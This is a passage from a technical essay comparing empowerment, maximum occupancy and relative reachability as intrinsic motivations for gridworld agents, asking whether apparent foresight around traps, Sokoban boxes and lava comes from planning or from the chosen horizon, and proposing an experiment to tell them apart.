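Relative reachability also depends on which states the agent loses, while empowerment without noise depends only on how many remain. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a fall in empowerment, but found that this would miss some damage. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase and the vase then broke, its empowerment might not change, so it would receive no penalty. The same problem arises with the hatch in the corridor at a three-step horizon, because dropping into the sealed room raises the agent's empowerment. Relative reachability penalises the agent for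 losing the corridor and does not reward it for gaining the room.

Some researchers have also considered penalising empowerment to keep an agent from having too much influence. Leike and colleagues warn that minimising empowerment directly could create perverse incentives. Turner and colleagues object that it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding." Duplicating an action doesn't change channel capacity, but the horizon is measured in actions, so empowerment changes if one action moves the agent two cells instead of one.

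### The maximum occupancy principle

Like empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle gives an agent something to do without a task. But it rewards the agent for acting in varied ways, not for being able to. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state under a policy π as

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

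The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result is. The weights α and β set their relative importance. The agent cannot move into walls, so it has fewer actions to choose from in a corner. In a terminal state, such as death, the only action is to do nothing. Both entropies then stay at zero forever, so the agent avoids death without a separate reward for survival.

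The second term treats noise differently than empowerment does. When the researchers made movement random in one of four rooms, agents with a positive β could be drawn to that room. Agents that looked further ahead were drawn to it less, because they could not reliably reach food there. A negative β would reward varied actions with predictable results, which the researchers say approximates empowerment.

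One experiment compared a maximum occupancy agent with an agent that greedily followed five-step empowerment, in a grid of four 5 × 5 rooms with a food source in each. The agents lost energy at every step and had to eat to keep moving. The maximum occupancy agent visited all four rooms and moved directly towards food when its energy was low. The empowerment agent alternated between the middle of one room and that room's food.

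*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that a maximum occupancy agent appears to have goals because the weight it gives to long-term paths offsets its tendency to be as varied as possible at every step. In the four rooms, the agent's discount factor was 0.99, which gives it a horizon of about 100 steps. The comparison therefore changed both the rule and how far ahead the agents looked.

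In the September 2026 study by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, food sources were in two opposite corners, and the agents again had very different horizons. The maximum occupancy agent, with a horizon of about 100 steps, visited both sources in 94 per cent of episodes and made 13.3 trips between them per thousand steps. The five-step empowerment agent stayed around one source, but the other lay beyond its horizon, so the result doesn't show that empowerment itself favours staying put. The difference in how much the agents vary their behaviour is more fundamental, because an empowerment agent that has found the highest-scoring cell has no reason to leave it, whereas a maximum occupancy agent gets more reward by continuing to vary its actions.

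### One box under three rules

The closed 5 × 5 room with one pushable box shows where the rules agree and differ. The agent can stay put or move in four directions, it senses the box, and there is no noise. The table covers two pushes, one from the interior to a wall and one along the wall into a corner. Empowerment has a long horizon. Relative reachability has no discount and compares each push with staying put.

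| | Interior to wall | Wall to corner |
|---|---|---|
| States the agent can reach, before and after | 600, 120 | 120, 24 |
| Fall in empowerment | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Available actions, added up over the agent's 24 possible cells | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

Empowerment and relative reachability both penalise each push, but by different amounts. Each push cuts the number of reachable states to a fifth, so empowerment, which here is the logarithm of that number, falls by the same amount both times. Relative reachability penalises the share of all 600 states that becomes unreachable, which is 480 states for the first push and 96 for the second. Its penalty for the first push is therefore five times as large, although only the second leaves the box completely stuck.

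Either push barely changes the value under maximum occupancy. Without noise or discounting, that value over n steps is the logarithm of the number of action sequences open to the agent, while empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different end states. The number of available actions stays at 100 because the box removes four moves wherever it is. In the interior, the box blocks no pushes, but the agent loses the four exits from the cell it occupies. Against a wall, the box blocks one push and removes three exits. In a corner, it blocks two pushes and removes two exits.

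In the long run, a box in the corner leaves the agent with the equivalent of about 4.44 free choices per step. An empty room would give it 4.46, which no box position can exceed because a box can only block moves. A maximum occupancy agent therefore has almost no reason to keep the box out of the corner, however far ahead it looks.

All three rules discourage the agent from entering a trap where it can no longer move at all, but they differ again at the hatch. Relative reachability penalises the drop whatever the size of the room below. With a horizon of four steps or more, a greedy empowerment-seeking agent does not drop. A maximum occupancy agent tends to drop because it has at most four actions in the corridor and up to five in the room. Beside the hatch, its probability of dropping at each step rises from 25 per cent if it ignores the future to about 63 per cent if its discount factor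 is close to 1.

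## Is this foresight, or an effect of the chosen horizon?

An agent that stays out of a trap may have predicted the loss, or it may have followed nearby scores that happened to point the right way. Its path looks the same in both cases. An agent has foresight, in a sense that an experimenter can check, if it passes three tests:

1. It avoids a loss that falls beyond its option horizon.
2. It changes course when only a distant consequence changes and everything nearby stays the same.
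3. Its choice depends on an internal prediction of that consequence, so altering the prediction alters the choice.

Avoiding a distant loss is weak evidence of foresight by itself. A box pushed into a corner is stuck on the next step and still stuck a thousand steps later, so an agent with a very short horizon avoids the permanent loss just by avoiding the immediate one. A test can rule out this explanation by changing only the distant consequence.

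### The range of an exact score

Suppose an agent looks d moves ahead and scores the states it finds there over n further steps. Its choice depends only on what could happen in its next n + d steps, so it makes the same choice in any two worlds that have the same rules for those steps. The limit is n + 1 steps for a greedy agent and n + m for a soft-horizon agent.

An agent with exact scores therefore can't react to a change beyond that range. Within the range, its choices depend on predictions, because the program works out where each action sequence leads. Anyone can confirm this by editing the program's map, for example by adding a false ladder below the hatch.

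An agent that learns its scores may have a longer range. A neural network that receives a picture of the whole maze can respond to any part of it, even if its training covered only a few steps at a time.

### Structure or settings

One common explanation for the apparent foresight is that the world has structure. In their 2008 comparison with centrality, Anthony and colleagues suggested that agents can adapt because of this structure, and that an arbitrary or random world would be extremely hard to learn. If nearby places reflect the structure, a short horizon is enough. In their later work on games, Anthony and colleagues added that the rules of a game often contain part of the task. Pac-Man is a survival game, so a player that protects its options also tends to survive.

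The other explanation is that the behavior results from the experimenter's settings. Two results from the same games paper support this. Raising m from 3 to 5 changed what the agent did with the box in the doorway, and the Pac-Man player did not try to escape when m was zero.

The maze's structure explains the agent's behavior well where the agent can undo every move. In the T-junction maze, a greedy agent leaves a dead end at every horizon from one to five steps, so the exact horizon hardly matters. The choice of horizon is a better explanation where moves are permanent. At the hatch, for example, adding one step to the horizon changes whether the agent drops. Nearby cells are poor evidence there because the inside of a sealed room looks much like the inside of an open hall.

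Anthony and colleagues left open what structure a world must have for local scores to reflect that structure. The traps suggest that the answer depends largely on whether the agent can go back. Neither explanation attributes much foresight to the agent, since its behavior is explained either by the layout of the world or by the horizon a person chose.

### A bridge over lava

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, by Salge, Glackin and Polani, describes the most striking case of apparent planning. Its agent can pick up and place earth blocks. It can climb one block at a time and falls if nothing is beneath it.

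The agent acts greedily, with an option horizon of 15 steps. To score each possible next state, the program tries 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counts the different locations where they end.

In one experiment, a stream of lava divides a world of 5 × 6 × 5 blocks. The agent dies if it is next to a lava block, and lava flows into some of the spaces it can dig out. The agent starts on the smaller side, with no goal on the other side and no penalty for dying. It usually picks up an earth block one block away from the stream, places it over the middle of the lava and walks across. Nearly all agents build this bridge straight away, then behave quite differently afterwards. They also usually leave in place the blocks that hold the lava back.

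The agent draws new random action sequences at every turn and keeps nothing from the previous turn, so it isn't following a plan. Salge and colleagues explain that each action raises the score a little. Holding a block gives the agent more options, and placing it over the lava then gives it even more.

Random sampling strengthens this effect. If a share p(s) of all action sequences ends in location s, the expected number of locations that k samples find is

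$$\sum_{s}\Big(1-(1-p(s))^{k}\Big)$$

With 1,000 samples, the program has a 63 per cent chance of finding a location where one sequence in 1,000 ends, but only about a 10 per cent chance if one in 10,000 ends there. Before the agent picks up a block, few random sequences complete the bridge. More do afterwards, so the estimate can rise even if the true number of reachable locations has hardly changed.

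### How local gains add up to a plan, and when they stop

A simple example shows why a greedy agent can complete a long task. Suppose it stands on an isolated platform of nine cells and needs k more actions to reach the first new cell, on a bridge it has yet to build. A long corridor lies beyond. If the agent can reach the whole platform within its horizon, and only its location counts, the number of outcomes is

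$$N = 9 + \max(0,\; n-k+1)$$

With n = 15 and k = 6, the agent can reach 19 locations, so its empowerment is 4.25 bits. Each useful action reduces k by one and leaves one more step to use on the far side, so the number of reachable locations rises to 20, then 21, and so on. The agent takes every step of the task because each one immediately increases its empowerment, though an observer would think it was following a plan.

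With n = 4, the same agent never starts, because its first useful action reduces k only from 6 to 5. That is still too far, so N stays at nine. In this example, the chain of gains begins only if k is at most n + 1.

The chain also stops if a necessary step lowers the score, although Salge and colleagues found that sampling errors sometimes make the agent take that step anyway.

An agent's score can include options that it never uses. Another agent in the same study could dig down but not climb back up, and it usually stayed on the surface. Its score still included the locations below, because it could have dug its way to them. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, "sustainable empowerment", that counts only states from which the agent could return. For this agent, that would leave the nine positions on the surface.

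### A flood that the agent notices late

In a third experiment, lava starts in one corner of a world of 8 × 3 × 7 blocks and spreads once every five turns. The agent starts in another corner and first moves to the middle, where the estimated number of reachable locations is similar for every action, between about 55 and 65. The agent begins to respond to the lava only when these estimates start to fall, around turn 10, as the lava cuts off more of the sampled paths.

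Most often the agent puts down a block at the level of the lava and stands on it. Sometimes this island is a single block and the agent does nothing more. In other runs it digs a hole, covers it and tunnels underground, or stops the lava with a dam and a trench. In about 50 trials, no agent died.

The agent has a good survival record, but the timing suggests limited foresight. Lava can spread only three times within the 15-step horizon, so the calculation at the start leaves out most of the flood. An agent that predicted the whole flood would have reason to build a dam early, while it still had plenty of ground to save. Instead, the agent usually ended up on a small island with few options left.

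The move underground also depends on the threat being close. At about turn 40 in one run, the estimates for all available actions were very low just after the agent dropped into its hole, then recovered as it dug. In a safe world, a greedy agent would probably not have made that move.

Salge and colleagues used 15-step empowerment scores and one-move lookahead throughout, so their results don't show how the behaviour depends on either number. They also didn't change a danger beyond the horizon while keeping everything nearby the same. The bridge is good evidence that a greedy agent can carry out a task of several steps, but not that the agent looks past its horizon.

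### Why no fixed horizon is enough for Sokoban

An agent with a longer horizon would detect more traps, but no fixed number of steps is enough to detect them all, as the example of the greedy agent pushing a box along a corridor showed. Letting the number of steps n grow with the size of the level also fails in the worst case.

*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) shows how to build Sokoban levels that imitate a computer with a finite memory tape. Such a level has a solution if and only if the computer's program halts in its accepting state, and the number of moves and pushes in the solution grows with the program's running time. Even with a short tape, a program that counts through every value of a 40-digit binary number takes more than a trillion steps.

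Deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is therefore PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though it may need exponential time. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* compares Sokoban with Sudoku, where a completed grid is a short proof that a solution exists. Some Sokoban levels have exponentially long solutions, which can't serve as short proofs. So if the horizon grows only polynomially with the size of the level, the shortest solutions to some levels will be longer than the horizon.

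The theorem is about the worst case and about levels with goals. In any single finite level, some horizon is long enough to cover every state the agent can ever reach. An 8 × 8 level with four boxes has at most about 38 million arrangements of boxes and player, so a horizon of that many steps is enough if the agent can stay put. Most useful warnings would need a far shorter horizon, but the experimenter can't know how much shorter without analysing the level.

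Puzzle-solving programs have the same difficulty and handle it by lengthening the search as they go. *On Grid Graph Reachability and Puzzle Games* (2023) describes a method that checks whether a plan of zero steps exists, then one step, then two, until it finds a plan. An empowerment-seeking agent has no goal, so it has no comparable test for when to stop lengthening its horizon.

### Counting goals instead of steps

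Another way to extend the horizon is to use larger steps. The solver in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* counts pushes and treats all the cells the player can walk to as one position. If an empowerment score did the same, pushing the box away from the blocked doorway would count as one step instead of three.

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, take this further by counting whole behaviours, such as walking to a lake and drinking. For each behaviour, their program works out in advance where and when it is likely to end. It can then jump from the end of one behaviour to the start of the next. The score is the channel capacity from a sequence of n behaviours to the resulting state and time:

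$$\mathfrak{E}_n(G \mid s) = \max_{p(o^n)} I(O^n;\, S, T \mid s)$$

Here oⁿ is a sequence of n behaviours and G is the set of predictions about how they end. Three behaviours may take hundreds of steps, so the same small n covers a much larger part of the world.

Ringstrom and Schrater tested this in a grid world with a locked door. They calculated every cell's score with and without the key, at n = 3, and took the difference. The key raised scores only near the door when n counted single steps, but across the whole map when n counted behaviours. Without the key, the agent could complete only one task, so it had nothing to choose between and its score was zero. They scaled each map to a maximum of 1, so the maps show where the key matters but not how much more it matters under one method than the other.

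Under this method, the experimenter still has to choose n and specify in the world model which actions in which places count as events worth reaching. If the model leaves out a trap, the agent can't detect it, whatever the value of n.

Searching also still takes a lot of computation. In one of Ringstrom and Schrater's planning examples, an agent needs ten dollars to enter a club and earns one dollar each time it collects passengers from two hotels and takes them to the airport. With three behaviours to choose from at each of 30 stages, there are about 206 trillion possible sequences. Adding the whole trip as a fourth behaviour cuts the plan to ten stages and the number of sequences to about a million. Ringstrom and Schrater warn that searching only among such combined behaviours may miss the solution to other problems.

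### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

Research on a different kind of agent provides an example of direct evidence of foresight. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that learned to solve Sokoban levels from reward. The network has no explicit model of the rules. It has three layers of memory cells, each arranged in a grid that matches the board, and it updates each layer three times per move.

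Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. They trained the probes to predict, for each square of the board, from which direction the player would next enter it, if at all, and in which direction a box would next leave it. These predictions cover the rest of the game, not a fixed number of steps. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that received only the board.

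The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network first formed an impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Making the agent wait five steps before acting made the plans more accurate, which suggests that the network was still searching.

To test whether the plans caused the behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They altered the memory cells so that the network represented the short route as unused and the start of the long one as the path to take. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The figures in brackets are for alterations of similar size based on untrained probes.

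| What they redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is strong evidence that internal predictions drive the agent's choices. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples.

These results don't necessarily apply to empowerment. The Sokoban network was rewarded for solving levels, which encouraged it to learn about consequences many moves away. Training a network to predict n-step scores gives it less incentive to represent anything beyond n steps. For their learned empowerment agents, Mohamed and Rezende, Ji and colleagues, and Garg and colleagues mostly report maps, example runs and performance on later tasks, which can't show whether the networks contain plans like the Sokoban network's. Researchers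 could test this with the same method, for example by finding a prediction that a route will close, removing that prediction, and seeing whether the agent still turns back.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To distinguish foresight from an effect of the chosen horizon, an experiment has to vary the option horizon, the planning depth and the distance to the trap independently. Two small layouts would be enough.

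In the first setup, the agent starts in a cell with two exits and must take one. Each leads through a one-way gate into a corridor of L cells. One corridor opens into a large hall, and the other ends in a wall. The experimenter swaps the two ends at random between runs, so the agent can't tell from the side alone which corridor leads to the hall.

If n + d is no greater than L, an agent with exact scores can't distinguish the two corridors and has to guess, so it should choose the hall in about 47 to 53 per cent of 1,000 runs. Once n + d exceeds L by a step or two, it should choose the hall every time. A sharp change at that point would confirm that the settings determine how far ahead the agent can look.

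The second layout makes the other exit more attractive by having it lead to the centre of a sealed 5 × 5 room. The corridor to the hall is ten cells long. The agent can also stay put once it has gone through either gate. Suppose it adds up the undiscounted scores of the states it is in after each of its next d moves. The log-count rule then gives the shortest planning depth d at which it would choose the corridor.

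| Option horizon | Planning depth needed to avoid the room |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 steps | No depth is enough |
| 3 steps | 77 moves |
| 4 steps | 32 moves |
| 8 steps | 11 moves |
| 13 steps or more | 1 move |

With a two-step horizon, the agent can reach 13 cells from the centre of the room and at most 13 from anywhere in the hall, so it never gains by walking along the corridor. At three steps the hall is slightly better, with 25 cells against 21, but the agent has to plan far ahead before that small advantage makes up for the walk. At 13 steps the corridor scores higher straight away.

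These numbers also depend on the distance to the hall. A greedy agent would need a horizon of nine steps with a five-cell corridor and 18 steps with a 15-cell corridor.

The same layouts could test learned agents. A researcher could train a network on short-horizon scores and then give it new mazes in which the difference lies beyond n + d. If the network still chose the hall, and switched sides when only the far ends were swapped, it would have done something the exact calculation cannot. The researcher could then use probes and alterations like those of Bush and colleagues to check whether the network was predicting the dead end or had only learned a visual cue that accompanied it.
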